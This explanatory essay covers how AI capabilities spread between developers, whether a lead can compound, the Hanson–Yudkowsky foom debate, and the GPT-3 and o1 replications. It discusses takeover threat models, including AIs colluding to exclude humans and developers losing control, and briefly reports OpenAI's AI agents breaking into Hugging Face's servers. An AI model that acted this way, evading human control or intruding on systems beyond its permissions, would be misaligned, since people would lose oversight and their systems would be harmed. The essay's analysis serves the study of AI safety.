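# How AI methods, models and chips spread between developers, and whether a lead can compound

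## What passes between AI developers, and what it means for a lead to compound

The few companies that train the most capable artificial intelligence (AI) models constantly learn from one another. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are the best known in the United States; DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and Alibaba are among the strongest in China. They read each other's papers, hire each other's staff and download models that rivals have released. Some also train on the answers of models whose owners forbid it. *Diffusion* is the spread of a method or capability from the developer that had it first to others. (The image-generation technique of the same name is unrelated.) The speed of diffusion bears on a dispute that the economist Robin Hanson and the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky began in 2008 over whether one AI project could turn an early advantage into a lasting hold on the most powerful systems.

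The *frontier* means the most capable models that exist at a given date. Developers often use a model internally before they sell it, and they never sell some of their models. The *public frontier* includes only released models, so it can be behind the true frontier. Outsiders can usually measure only the public frontier.

### What goes into a model

A modern AI model is a neural network, which consists of layers of simple processing units joined by connections of varying strength. The strengths are numbers called *weights*, and a large model has billions of them. The *architecture* is the design that stays fixed while the model learns its weights, such as the number of layers and how they connect. Most current models use an architecture called the transformer, which has a mechanism for picking out the parts of the input that matter most.

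A training algorithm sets a model's weights by repeatedly comparing the model's output with the desired one and adjusting the weights to shrink the error. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) divides this work into two main stages. In pre-training, the model processes billions or trillions of examples of text, images or sound, which takes weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips. In post-training, developers refine the model with selected examples and with reinforcement learning, which rewards good outputs and penalises bad ones. Both stages need data and code that spreads the calculation across the chips and keeps them busy.

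They also need *compute*, the computation available for training, experiments and running finished models. Developers measure it in floating-point operations (FLOP), which are single arithmetic steps, or in money spent. Building a leading system from scratch now costs hundreds of millions of dollars.

How much capability a developer gets for its money depends on *compute efficiency*, the capability obtained per unit of compute. Better algorithms and better data raise it. *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities* (Pilz, Heim and Brown, 2023) measures compute in dollars, so by its definition cheaper chips raise compute efficiency too. In the paper's example, training an image classifier to 93% accuracy on a standard test set cost over $1,000 in 2017 and about $5 in 2021.

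### What a rival can copy, rebuild or buy

A model's weights are stored as a file. Toner (2026), in *Testimony before the U.S. Senate Committee on the Judiciary*, says the file for a leading model is likely several terabytes, which makes it awkward to smuggle out of a company but trivial to copy afterwards. Whoever has the file can run and modify the model without the team, the months of research or the money that went into it. The file doesn't include the procedure used to train the model, so a developer that obtains a rival's weights reaches the rival's level at once but learns much less about how to train the next model.

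Code and datasets are also files, so anyone who has them can copy them just as easily. Ideas on their own are as easy to copy. Toner, a former OpenAI board member who now leads a technology policy centre at Georgetown University, notes that an algorithmic secret is often a few sentences long, or perhaps just one.

A sentence describing a method is still far from a working system. Someone has to write the code, assemble comparable data, find the settings that the description left out and discover which plausible variations fail. This work takes skill and trial runs. Pilz and colleagues stress that training on large amounts of compute is itself a hard engineering problem, because spreading one training run over more chips creates bottlenecks that leave hardware idle. A follower does have the advantage of knowing that such a system can be built.

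Finally, developers have to get compute from a supplier. Many developers can use the same file at once, but a chip that is busy with one developer's training run is unavailable for another's. Stealing chip designs doesn't help much either because, as Toner points out, they are of limited use to anyone without access to leading-edge factories. One Taiwanese company, TSMC, runs the great majority of those factories.

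### The channels

Seven routes carry most of the traffic.

- Papers carry ideas and test results. They carry fewer than they used to: OpenAI described the architecture, data and algorithms of its GPT-2 model in 2019, and by Pilz and colleagues' account published almost none of this for GPT-4 in 2023.
- Open code gives other developers working software for training or running models, and so spares them part of the rebuilding.
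- Released weights hand over a finished model. An *open-weight model* is one whose weights anyone can download, whether or not its data and training code are public. Most such releases omit both, which is why the *International AI Safety Report 2026* declines to call them open source.
- Model outputs can serve as training material. *Distillation* means training one model on the outputs of another, usually stronger, model. Companies do it routinely with their own models to make smaller and cheaper versions; the quarrels concern distillation from a competitor's. It cannot reproduce a model wholesale, and it needs a teacher model that already exists.
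- People change jobs and take their know-how along. In July 2026 the prominent researcher Noam Shazeer left Google for OpenAI and the Nobel laureate John Jumper left it for Anthropic, according to Axios' *AI's talent wars have a loyalty problem* (2026).
- Theft can take anything that exists as a file or a message. In 2023 an intruder got into OpenAI's internal communication channels and extracted details of how the company builds its technology. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* knew of no publicly confirmed theft of model weights as of December 2025.
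- The sale and rental of chips spread computing capacity, and with it the means to use whatever came through the other six.

The barriers against theft are still modest. Two people familiar with the matter placed OpenAI and Anthropic at or just below level 3 on RAND's widely used five-level security scale, according to a Financial Times report relayed by Daily Sabah in *OpenAI, Anthropic models vulnerable to state-backed hackers*.

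Two developers can also arrive at the same method independently, working from the same earlier research, which makes copying hard to prove from results alone. *Strategic Competition and Convergence in LLM Leaderboards* (2026) compares developers' new models with their previous ones, one area of ability at a time, and finds that developers improve most where they lag. When the analysis separates the developer's own earlier score from the best rival's score, the new model's score depends on the developer's earlier score, and the rival's score has no detectable effect (an estimate of −0.078 with a standard error of 0.116). Developers may therefore be fixing their weak spots, where improvement is easiest, rather than copying whoever is ahead.

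### Three ways to measure a lead

"Six months ahead" can mean several things. Gan (2026) distinguishes three of them in *Agreements Have a Clock*, an economic model of a possible pause in AI development. The *capability gap* is the difference between leader and follower on some capability scale at one date. The *calendar lag* is the time since the leader was at the follower's current level. The *catch-up time* is how long the follower would need to reach the leader if the leader stopped.

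Suppose the leader is at 100 points and the follower at 40, and both gain 10 points a month. The capability gap is 60 points and the calendar lag is six months. Suppose also that only 2 of the follower's 10 monthly points come from its own research. The other 8 come from copying, which slows as the gap narrows because there is less left to copy. If the leader stops, the follower at first closes 10 points a month, but only 6 a month once the gap is down to 30. After six months it is still about 19 points behind, and it takes roughly twelve months to catch up.

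The catch-up time here is twice the calendar lag, the same ratio as in Gan's main scenario. In that scenario, too, the follower gets about four fifths of its initial progress from diffusion. That share comes from a model Gan fitted to another group's guesses about lag and catch-up time, not from measurements of a real developer. Catch-up can also take less time than the lag. In the same model, a follower six months behind but with as much compute as the leader catches up in 4.4 months, because its own research is fast.

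When progress is speeding up, the lag can also shrink while the gap stays constant or even grows. If the leader had covered the last 60 points at 20 a month, the same gap would be a lag of only three months.

### A head start against copying

Being ahead can speed further progress. The developer with the best model can use it for research, and Toner reports that frontier companies increasingly automate their work with their own models, some of them unreleased. Many AI researchers and company heads think this could become a runaway feedback loop. A better model also earns more revenue, which pays for more compute for larger training runs and more experiments. OpenAI's GPT-3 cost about $4.6 million to train in 2020, and GPT-4 reportedly cost up to $100 million three years later, a rise in spending that few followers could match.

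Copying pulls the other way. A follower skips the dead ends, and the further behind it is, the more there is to take.

A *compounding lead* is one that grows because being ahead speeds further progress more than copying helps followers. This is a stronger condition than merely lasting. In the example above, suppose the leader speeds up from 10 to 12 points a month and stays at that rate. The gap widens, but a wider gap means more copying, and once the gap reaches 75 points, the follower also gains 12 points a month and the lead stops growing. For the lead to keep growing, the leader must keep accelerating or copying must get harder. The extreme case is a *local takeoff*, in which very fast progress confined to one AI project leaves all others far behind. Later work has used equations to weigh a head start against copying when AI itself does the research.

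It would be a mistake to assume that free copying of methods brings everyone level. Pilz and colleagues write a model's performance *p* as

*p* = *f*ₐ(*f*ₕ(*i*)),

where *i* is the money invested in training compute, *f*ₕ converts money into operations, and *f*ₐ converts operations into performance. Progress in chips and algorithms raises both functions. At a fixed performance, the required investment falls, and more developers can afford it; they call this the access effect. At a fixed investment, the performance rises, for the biggest spender as much as for anyone; this is the performance effect. Even if every developer gets every improvement on the same day, whoever spends the most stays in front and reaches each new capability first.

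They name one case in which laggards do catch up, when performance reaches a ceiling beyond which further gains are worth little. Handwritten digit recognition reached that ceiling in the early 2000s. Even at the ceiling, the early leader may keep its customers if switching to a rival is difficult or expensive. Where developers compete head to head, as in financial trading, a developer with a small edge in performance can take most of the reward. Leaders also keep some algorithmic advances to themselves, which widens the gap.

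### Why the answer matters for catastrophic risk

A lead that compounded for long enough could leave one company or government with systems that no rival could match, and perhaps with an economic and military advantage that no one could check. If the developer lost control of such a system, nobody else would have a comparable one to resist it with. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) acknowledges that some models might enable acute misuse if released with open weights, while others might concentrate large amounts of power if their owners keep them closed.

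Fast diffusion brings a risk of misuse. Pilz and colleagues argue that dangerous capabilities, such as help with designing biological weapons, will mostly appear first in the models of the largest spenders, then come within reach of smaller companies and eventually individuals. The owner of a closed model can watch for misuse. Anthropic has banned accounts that used its Claude models in ways that could support biological weapons development, and CBS News' *Open-weight AI models are more vulnerable to manipulation and can lack oversight* reports that it discovered this use partly because it runs the models on a system it oversees. Nobody can monitor a downloaded model in this way, and users can remove its safeguards. The developer also cannot recall it.

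The lag gives defenders time to prepare. *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, from the UK's AI Security Institute, argues that people with access to the best closed models can use this time to fix weaknesses before the same abilities circulate without safeguards. The institute put the lag for cyberattack skills at four to seven months in mid-2026. How useful that time is depends on the field. A stronger model may well find a software flaw before a weaker one exploits it. Pilz and colleagues are less hopeful about biology, because even a very capable model may not readily find a cure for a toxic agent that a somewhat weaker one helped to design.

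Diffusion can help defenders too. CBS News reports that when OpenAI's AI agents broke into the servers of Hugging Face, a company that hosts open models, Hugging Face's staff turned to open-weight models to investigate because the safeguards on leading closed models had misclassified their analysis as an attack.

A lead also gives a developer time to slow down. The catch-up time is the longest that a leader could halt, for safety research or any other reason, without losing first place. A leader that looks only at its calendar lag may misjudge how long that is. When several developers are nearly level, none of them has much time to spare, and a halt requires all of them to agree. Pilz and colleagues expect even an agreed pause to work only while few developers can build the dangerous system, and that number grows during the pause as compute efficiency rises.

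## The 2008 Hanson–Yudkowsky debate on whether AI projects would share improvements

Hanson and Yudkowsky argued in late 2008 through a long series of posts on *Overcoming Bias*, a blog they then shared. *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate* (Hanson and Yudkowsky, 2013) collects the posts, a debate they held in person in 2011, and some later essays. "Foom" was their word for a very fast rise in an AI's abilities.

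Hanson and Yudkowsky both thought that machine intelligence would probably arrive within a century and that its impact would be almost unprecedented. Hanson thought it slightly more likely to come first from *emulations*, which are computer copies of scanned human brains, while Yudkowsky expected programmers to write it. They disagreed most about the chance that a single hand-written AI would suddenly and without warning go from nearly powerless to overwhelmingly powerful. Hanson put that chance below 1% and believed Yudkowsky put it above 10%.

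### UberTool and Engelbart's team

Hanson opened with an imaginary company called UberTool. Some tools help people make other tools, sometimes in a loop. For example, better computers let engineers design better chips, which go into better computers. When such loops are short and strong, a whole set of tools can improve quickly for a while. Hanson counted at most three such bursts in human history that substantially changed the growth rate of the world economy.

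UberTool plans to start another one in private. It may sell a few minor patents, but it will keep its main improvements and use them to make its own tool builders more productive. It will stay closed until its costs are so low that it can enter and dominate most industries. Hanson asked his readers what would convince them, as venture capitalists, that this plan had even a tiny chance.

The closest real case Hanson knew was that of Douglas Engelbart, a computer pioneer who proposed in 1962 to use computers to build a rapidly improving set of tools for thinking. Engelbart led a skilled team that worked on the plan for years, and in 1968 he showed a thousand computer professionals the mouse, hypertext, email and video conferencing. If a head start in self-improving tools could compound, this team had about as good a chance as anyone of benefiting. But it lost most of its funding in the early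 1970s and dispersed, and its tools had not even made it unusually good at improving them. Hanson concluded that a few key insights are rarely enough, because most tools also need thousands of small insights, which usually build up in a large community of makers and users.

Yudkowsky agreed that Engelbart could not have pulled ahead of the world, but he gave different reasons in "Engelbart: Insufficiently Recursive". He argued that a word processor helps with typing and moving text around, but not with the hidden mental work of having a good idea. If the visible chores make up only a tenth as much of the work as Engelbart supposed, an expected gain of 20% shrinks to 2%.

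Engelbart's team also got nearly all its technology from outside, so it couldn't speed up most of what it depended on. If a team makes a share *s* of the progress it uses, and its own productivity rises by *g*, its overall rate of progress rises by roughly *s* × *g*. In Yudkowsky's example, *s* is 1% and *g* is 50%, so the overall gain is 0.5%, which is easy to miss. He compared this to uranium in a reactor, where a chain reaction grows only if each splitting atom causes, on average, more than one other atom to split. A cascade of improvements likewise dies out unless each one leads to enough further improvement.

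An AI that did its own research would have a much larger *s*. In "Total Nano Domination", Yudkowsky imagined several countries racing to run emulated researchers at 10,000 times human speed. At that speed, fifty minutes is nearly a year of research. A country that finds a 50% speed-up fifty minutes before its rivals gains about half a year of extra thinking time to look for the next one. Yudkowsky conceded that the advantage wouldn't compound much if each group got most of its research from the others.

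Hanson expected that. He replied with extracts from his 1999 essay "Dreams of Autarky", in which he accused futurists of imagining space colonies, factories and AIs that are far more self-sufficient than anything in a modern economy. He wrote that small isolated groups become more capable over time, but that small groups that trade remain far more capable. In the notation above, the two men disagreed about how large *s* could become for a single AI project.

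### What lets the best competitor pull away

In "Friendliness Factors" Hanson listed conditions that affect how far the winner of a competition finishes ahead. He had in mind several firms making the next lawnmower or mobile phone, and wanted to know how much better the best product would be than the second best or the average. These are the conditions from his list that bear most on AI developers:

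| Factor | Effect on the winner's margin | How it works |
|---|---|---|
| Resource variance | Widens it | Competitors with unequal resources perform unequally |
| Cumulative advantage | Widens it | Past wins help a competitor win again |
| Grab it first | Widens it | Whoever first seizes a valuable resource that is cheap to defend gains a further edge |
| Lumpy design | Widens it | Quality depends on a few crucial choices more than on many small ones |
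| Legal barriers | Can widen it | Laws may stop competitors from sharing standards, information or inputs |
| Interdependence | Narrows it | Firms buy inputs from one another, so suppliers gain when the winner does |
| Information leaks | Narrows it | Rivals copy the best |
| Shared standards | Narrows it | Firms with similar designs can understand and use what leaks |
| Number of competitors | Mixed | With more of them, the best is less far ahead of the second best but further ahead of the average |

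Hanson thought history favoured the narrowing factors. The form of life we descend from seems to have wiped out all trace of any other, whereas farming and industry spread their gains far more evenly. He attributed this mainly to information leaking more easily over time, partly because of shared standards.

Yudkowsky accepted the whole list and added to it. His additions included *structure variance*, meaning that competitors' results vary more when their designs differ more, and *recursivity*, the speed at which a competitor's output becomes its own input. He focused mostly on recursivity and cumulative advantage, which he thought explained why human brains took over the world and Engelbart did not. He also expected competitors to share less when racing for one decisive prize than when earning gradual profits. Hanson wasn't sure what recursivity meant, and saw no reason for AIs to have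 more cumulative advantage than human teams with tools.

Hanson gave the factors no weights, so we can't tell from the list who wins. But it does show that leaks matter more when developers share standards, because a rival's trick is much more useful to a developer whose system works the same way than to one whose system works quite differently.

### Why Yudkowsky expected improvements to stay local

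In "Permitted Possibilities and Locality", Yudkowsky argued against the idea of shared progress. He began by summarising what Hanson expected from AI, and warned that his summary might be a caricature. In it, many specialised AIs, each at least as good as people in its own field, trade knowledge and skills. The whole economy speeds up, and the gains reach everyone who trades.

Yudkowsky doubted that there would be AIs with human-level skill in only one field. He argued that research in biology requires forming hypotheses, planning ahead and handling abstract ideas, and that an AI that could do all this could learn many other jobs as well. He compared a human-level specialist to an economy that can manufacture toasters but not dishwashers or light bulbs. If he was right, a capable AI would be a fairly complete mind and would have less need to buy skills from others.

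Yudkowsky also doubted that AIs could trade what they had learned. If two AIs with identical code saw an apple for the first time, each would form its own concept of the apple and build further concepts on top of it. Their thoughts would then be, in effect, in different languages, and neither AI could simply copy the other's. They would need a special language for sharing knowledge, and sharing would be much harder if their architectures differed too. He cited the AI field of 2008, in which a programmer could get a database of chess games, but nobody sold knowledge that a new program could use ready-made. It was easier to give the program examples and let it learn again, and cheaper computing would make this easier still.

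Code changes are hard to share for the same reason, since an AI can change its own program far more easily than it can adapt that change to a program written differently. Yudkowsky made an exception for general algorithms, and thought the major ones might be well worth selling. But an AI that can understand a new algorithm, see what it is for and build it into itself can already do AI research, and he expected a takeoff to start at or below roughly that level of ability. Many such AIs could therefore swap improvements only if no takeoff had happened before they reached that level.

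From these steps he concluded that each improvement would help its owner find the next one but do little for anyone else, so the "compound interest" on improvements would stay inside one project.

Some of the steps are stronger than others. The point about algorithms assumes that a takeoff begins roughly when an AI becomes able to do AI theory, which is much of what Hanson doubted. Yudkowsky said openly that the rest depends on AI projects continuing to have incompatible architectures, as they did at the conferences he attended.

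### Hanson's replies

In "Shared AI Wins," Hanson took the variety of AI designs as a sign that the field was young. Almost every new technology, he wrote, first appears in a wide range of forms, such as steam-powered cars and mail sent through pneumatic tubes. Later the field settles on a design that comes to seem obvious, and people who stick with odd standards tend to end up on the margins. He argued that academic AI researchers could get by with incompatible systems because they cared more about publishing papers than about making real systems, while commercial developers try much harder to match standards and share sources. Loners who start from scratch, he wrote, rarely beat established groups that can pool their improvements.

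"Wrapping Up" introduced a distinction between a system's *content*, its small modular features, and its *architecture*, its most important and least modular ones. Architecture in this sense covers more than the layout of a neural network and would presumably include the learning algorithm. If AIs get better mainly by accumulating content, and most developers follow common standards, developers can use one another's content, and the whole AI industry may grow very fast without any one project getting far ahead. If architecture matters more, whoever finds the right design may get far ahead of everyone else.

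Yudkowsky held that intelligence depends mostly on architecture, and that architecture depends mostly on deep insights. He thought an AI would still need information, but that a well-designed one would learn so efficiently that a small group of programmers could teach it at first, and it could then learn from a huge pool of electronic data. He and Hanson also disagreed about what counted as content and what counted as architecture. Hanson counted a baby's inborn sense of which patterns to notice as content. Yudkowsky expected programmers to write some of that into the system and the AI to work out the rest as it developed.

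Hanson then considered a series of twenty insights, each doubling the system's power, just enough for it to find the next. Together they would multiply its power by 2²⁰, or about a million, which he called nowhere near enough. In "What Core Argument?" he estimated that an AI that went from much weaker than one person to stronger than the whole world would have to grow by a factor of more than 10²⁰. (He equated this with sixty doublings, though it takes about 66.) In AI research he saw endless variations on a few recycled architectural ideas and no dense run of powerful new ones.

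Yudkowsky disagreed with Hanson about how far the AI had to improve, but not about the multiplication. He expected programmers to spend some years bringing the AI to a critical point. From there it would need two to six orders of magnitude of improvement (a factor of a hundred to a million) to develop nanotechnology that builds things from atoms, and the remaining growth would follow. If both men had the same scale in mind, Hanson's twenty insights would just about cover that range. The dispute then depends on how capable an AI is when it takes over its own improvement and how capable it must be to invent something decisive, and neither man had measurements that could settle this.

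Hanson was also unpersuaded by Yudkowsky's growth mathematics. He argued that in any economy dozens of factors speed one another up while diminishing returns slow them down, and the usual result is steady exponential growth. In his view, it is easy to get explosive growth in a model by picking two factors that reinforce each other and leaving out everything else.

Years later, when Yudkowsky read progress in computer Go as support for his side, Hanson restated the issue as one about software. He argued that a small, secretive team can pull ahead with a single product because one innovation sometimes improves it a lot. Nations grow more steadily because their output combines the work of many teams, and a nation that stopped sharing with others would mostly hurt itself. A Go program has a narrow range of abilities, like an ordinary product, but human-level general AI would cover almost all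 the mental tasks in an economy, so its range would be more like a nation's. If it develops as other software does, Hanson argued, many teams in many firms will build it and share a great deal, and none will be very far ahead. He invited anyone who expected otherwise to assemble a dataset of software innovations and show that some class of AI programs departs from the usual pattern.

The comparison with a nation is imperfect because a single company can now make a very broad product, such as a model that writes software, translates and answers medical questions. But the company still relies on outside chips, published methods and text that millions of other people wrote. Hanson's point therefore holds better for the inputs to general AI than for the number of teams that build it.

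### If the AIs share only with one another

Yudkowsky argued that even if he was wrong about locality, and AIs traded content, code and insights so freely that each got most of its improvements from others, people still couldn't take part. The human brain is undocumented and hard to upgrade. Applying the AIs' discoveries even to emulated brains would be immensely hard, and biological neurons would still fire at most about a hundred times a second. He compared humanity to a country that no one can invest in and that can't adopt new technology. AIs that think thousands of times faster than people would also have little reason to stop and explain things to humans.

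In the comments under "Wrapping Up", Yudkowsky told Hanson that it is much easier to argue that AIs won't get far ahead of each other than to argue that AIs as a group won't get far ahead of humans. He added that AIs that did not value people could easily agree to exclude them.

Hanson disagreed about how easy such an agreement would be. He argued that large-scale cooperation depends on institutions such as property rights, which AIs would need to keep the peace among themselves, and that exterminating humans would endanger those institutions. He also asked why anyone should assume that AIs not specially designed to be friendly would be wholly selfish.

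The fallback limits how much to expect from diffusion. Copying between developers can stop one of them from dominating the rest, but it doesn't keep people in control of the resulting AIs, and it may spread an uncontrollable kind of AI to more places.

### How the premises have fared

*Yudkowsky vs Hanson on FOOM*, a 2023 retrospective, looked through the book for predictions that later events could test, and scored them by which man's readers would have been more surprised by what happened. Hanson comes out slightly ahead, but the result ranges from a rough tie to a clear win for him, depending on how much weight each topic gets. Commenters disputed several of the verdicts, and their objections are often more useful than the score.

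Hanson's most accurate prediction was that designs would converge. Developers settled on neural networks, and largely on the transformer, so a better transformer can help with language, speech and images. Some developers have built on DeepSeek's published design. Yudkowsky's condition that architectures be incompatible has not held, and methods that human researchers discover have spread between developers.

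One commenter defended Yudkowsky by taking "source code" to mean a network's weights, which hold a modern AI's skills and are the nearest thing it has to the self-written program Yudkowsky imagined. An adjustment that improves one network's weights is close to useless in another. This reading is fair, and it separates two ways an AI might improve itself. If the AI discovers a better training method, any rival that learns of the method can try it, but if it only adjusts its own weights, a rival would need a copy of them or would have to learn from the model's outputs.

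The record on learned content is mixed. *Yudkowsky vs Hanson on FOOM* sides with Hanson here too. Engineers routinely reuse one network's internal representations for new tasks, and they can adapt a language model to handle images without enormous difficulty. They can also average the weights of two models that started from the same one and get a sensible mixture. One commenter replied that two language models still had no practical way to exchange their internal knowledge. Another pointed out that averaging also works for language models, as long as they share their initial weights and early training. Separately built models don't share these, and developers were still training most new large models from scratch. Yudkowsky was close to right about the direct exchange of thoughts between independently built systems.

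Developers can get much of what they want without such an exchange. A copied file of weights contains the whole model, so nothing needs to be translated. Distillation works even between different architectures, because the student learns from the teacher's knowledge in the form of ordinary text. Language models have had a common language from the start, since they all learn from human writing. Yudkowsky had said that it was easier to share examples and redo the learning. Distillation does this with examples that carry some of what another AI has already learned. The student's developer still has to pay for training, and the value of a rival's outputs is disputed.

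Yudkowsky was most wrong about compute. He guessed roughly that a 2008 desktop computer, or perhaps even one from 1996, could run a mind about as smart as a human's if someone knew how to write it. Hanson said in 2011 that AI succeeds when hardware gets cheap enough to apply old methods more vigorously. This describes AlexNet well, the 2012 image-recognition system that people usually treat as the start of modern deep learning. It combined known techniques with graphics chips that made a much larger network practical. According to one comment on the retrospective, compute per training run grew more than 10,000-fold between 2012 and 2020, while the efficiency of algorithms improved 44-fold on one measure.

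The comparison is less lopsided than it looks because much of the growth in compute came from higher spending, not cheaper chips. One commenter guessed that researchers in 2008 could have trained a small modern language model within a year if given the recipe, but would have needed many years if given today's chips without it. Another objected that the 44-fold figure describes one narrow task and overstates general progress in algorithms. Later studies have tried to measure compute's contribution to performance more directly. Running a finished model also takes far less hardware than training one, which is a small point in Yudkowsky's favour.

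The cost of compute makes it less likely that a small project in a basement could grow unnoticed and take over, which is the scenario the two men mostly argued about. A project that needs vast numbers of chips has to buy them from others, so it is interdependent in the way Hanson described. But expensive compute also favours the biggest spenders, through two factors from the other half of his list, resource variance and cumulative advantage. Even if Hanson is right about the basement project, a few very large companies could still stay ahead permanently.

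Hanson was also clearly wrong on some points. He admired Cyc, a project whose staff entered knowledge by hand as logical statements, and he expected serious AI projects to import its contents. Yudkowsky thought nearly all of Cyc was bogus, and the leading AI systems have not used it. Brain emulations looked as distant in 2023 as they had in 2008. Hanson also dismissed as "pure fantasy" the idea of reaching human-level intelligence by feeding raw data into the right mathematical architecture, but today's training is much closer to that approach than to Cyc.

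### What nobody can score yet

However, these data are largely human writing, which is full of the content Hanson thought so important, so it is very hard to judge who was right about content and architecture. Yudkowsky pointed to AlphaGo Zero, a 2017 program that learned Go by playing against itself and surpassed its predecessors without seeing a human game. He thought it had improved because it discarded centuries of accumulated human skill. Hanson thought this was weak evidence, because he had always allowed that narrow tools could progress quickly without much content. GPT-4 is evidence for Hanson's view, since it learned from a significant fraction of everything people have written. Models have since learned more from their own attempts, through reinforcement learning, which shifts the evidence partly back towards Yudkowsky's view.

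Insights are also hard to count, because neither Hanson nor Yudkowsky said in advance what would count as one. In 2011 Yudkowsky thought that about ten might separate existing AI from human-level AI, or perhaps only one or two important ones. Hanson expected a great many small ones. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, has described GPT-4 as a long list of small improvements on GPT-3, which seems to fit Hanson's view. Some commenters replied that the transformer is one simple idea and that most of what followed was scale and engineering, which seems to fit Yudkowsky's.

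Some of the predictions are also remembered as better than they were. Yudkowsky later recalled arguing in the debate that a system without special parts for each skill could still master many fields, and he said that Hanson would not have expected a model like GPT-3. The retrospective reports that a search of the book did not find the example Yudkowsky remembered. The nearest passage, about toasters, concerns the range of an AI's abilities, not the simplicity of its design. One commenter nevertheless thought that very general architectures had clearly favoured Yudkowsky, and that huge investment and large projects selling to the whole world had clearly favoured Hanson.

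The retrospective can't test the central prediction, because Yudkowsky was describing AIs that improve themselves, and the retrospective stops in 2023, when people still did nearly all AI research. People spread improvements by reading papers, changing jobs and taking up their rivals' methods. A developer whose AIs did most of its research could have a large *s* even if every competitor used the same architecture, provided that it kept its discoveries secret. Shared designs have removed the barrier that Yudkowsky relied on, but they don't stop a developer from keeping secrets, though they do make each leak more useful to whoever receives it.

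Hanson's and Yudkowsky's original probabilities also remain unscored. Someone who gives a local takeoff a 10% chance thinks one probably won't happen, so its absence since 2008 is weak evidence about which probability was better.

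## GPT-3 and o1: two advances rebuilt by outsiders

OpenAI published the method behind GPT-3, its large language model of 2020, and withheld most of the method behind o1, its reasoning model of 2024. Yet almost two years passed before anyone outside OpenAI reproduced GPT-3 and shared the result, while DeepSeek roughly matched o1 on published tests in about four months. Most of the difference comes from what followers had to buy and what they already had, which suggests that secrecy was not the main obstacle to diffusion.

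### GPT-3: published in 2020, reproduced in 2022

OpenAI's paper of May 2020 described GPT-3, a network with 175 billion weights that had learned to predict text. The paper gave the architecture and the training settings, but OpenAI kept the weights, the training code and the dataset private. Outsiders could use the model only through OpenAI's service.

Ben Cottier traced what happened next in Rethink Priorities' *Understanding the diffusion of large language models*, a series of case studies from 2022. Cottier called a model GPT-3-like if it learned to predict text, used all its weights on every input and took at least 10²³ operations to train, about a third as many as GPT-3 itself. How long the followers took depends on which event one counts:

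| Time after GPT-3's publication | Event |
|---|---|
| 7 months | DeepMind finished Gopher, a better model, and kept it private for another year |
| 12 months | The South Korean company Naver announced HyperCLOVA, the first publicly known model of this kind from another developer |
| 23 months | Meta released OPT-175B, the first successful attempt to reproduce GPT-3 itself, and let approved researchers download the weights |

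OPT-175B was about 2% less accurate than GPT-3 on average across the 14 tests given to both models. As late as November 2022, Cottier was 90% confident that the public could not yet freely download any model clearly better than GPT-3.

Compute was the main obstacle. Cottier estimates that the computing for GPT-3's final training run cost $12 million, with a 90% interval of $5 million to $33 million. Preliminary experiments and failed attempts bring the total to about $49 million. Another estimate for the final run alone is $4.6 million. Two years later, Meta paid much less, about $1.7 million for the final run and $6 million in all, partly because its chips were up to six times as efficient. Its core team had 11 people, compared with OpenAI's 25.

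Engineering skill was the next obstacle, and money could partly replace it. Cottier estimates that a developer with only $2 million for compute would have needed talent and hardware that just three to seven labs had. With $10 million, it could have afforded some failed runs and wasted chip time, so about four people with a combined two years' experience of training large language models would have been enough.

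EleutherAI, an independent research collective, had neither sum. It set out to reproduce GPT-3 on chips that a cloud company lent it for free, and ended up with a model of 20 billion weights. One of its lead contributors later guessed there was a 40–50% chance that the group had the necessary skill and lacked only the chips.

Google and DeepMind, which were still separate labs, had the chips, the engineers and the data. According to Cottier, they had not realized how useful such models would be or how predictably the models would improve with size. Once GPT-3 had shown this, both labs built their own.

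### How earlier releases prepared the way

Followers used other groups' research, software and data as well as OpenAI's paper. In 2019 Nvidia had published Megatron-LM, free software for training very large transformers, and in 2021 it co-wrote a paper on spreading one training run over thousands of chips. Meta, EleutherAI and the Israeli company AI21 Labs all built on Megatron-LM. EleutherAI also released a large text dataset called the Pile, and Meta used part of it for OPT-175B.

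The spread of tools, datasets, smaller models and published details makes it easier to rebuild a model whose owner never releases it, a process Cottier calls a *diffusion cascade*. Cottier's estimates for single items are modest. EleutherAI saved about a month by copying GPT-3's published settings. It lost about two months because nobody had released suitable training code, and about four weeks because it had no ready-made dataset. Meta had more engineers and lost only about two weeks to the lack of code. Open tools therefore helped the weaker followers most, and Cottier doubts that they made much difference to Google or DeepMind.

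Developers also slowed the spread by publishing late. OpenAI finished training GPT-3 about seven months before the paper came out, and Cottier thinks the paper could have been ready four months sooner. DeepMind published its Gopher paper a year after training the model, about nine months later than necessary. Both seem to have waited partly to delay wide access to a powerful model.

By delaying publication, OpenAI could keep an idea to itself only until another developer had it too. Cottier estimates that without the relevant papers, another developer would have taken about six months to either discover the laws that predict the gains from scale or build a model as capable as GPT-3. The 90% interval is one to 18 months.

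These numbers are rough. Cottier warns that many of them span a factor of ten and that they come from a few cases in one narrow field. The dates and the list of who succeeded are much more certain than the estimates of what caused each delay.

### What OpenAI disclosed about o1

A *reasoning model* writes out a long series of intermediate steps, called a chain of thought, before it answers. OpenAI's *Learning to reason with LLMs* (2024) introduced o1 on 12 September 2024 and showed how much the chain of thought helped. On the 2024 AIME, a competition for strong American high-school mathematicians, OpenAI's earlier model GPT-4o solved 12% of the problems on average, while o1 solved 74% with one attempt at each.

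OpenAI also disclosed its general approach, which was to use large-scale reinforcement learning to improve the model's chain of thought. It reported that accuracy rose smoothly with more of this training and with more time to work on each question. It also published several full chains of thought as examples.

The announcement did not name the algorithm, describe the training problems or explain how OpenAI rewarded the answers. Its charts showed accuracy rising with compute but gave no absolute amounts of compute. OpenAI also hid the raw chains of thought from users and showed them a model-generated summary instead. It wanted to leave the chains unaltered so that it could monitor them for signs of manipulation, and it did not want users to see unfiltered text. It also cited competitive advantage. Willison complained in *Notes on OpenAI's new o1 chain-of-thought models* that developers had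 to pay for the hidden text.

o1's raw chains of thought were worth protecting, because a rival with plenty of them could have skipped much of the work that DeepSeek went on to do. *What went into training DeepSeek R1*, by Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI development, points out that a limited amount of training on reasoning examples is enough to turn an ordinary language model into a competent reasoner.

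### Reinforcement learning on checkable answers

DeepSeek released its own reasoning model, R1, on 20 January 2025, with its weights and a paper, *DeepSeek-R1* (Guo, Yang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025). The team started from DeepSeek-V3-Base, a language model the company had already pre-trained, and gave it problems whose answers a program can check.

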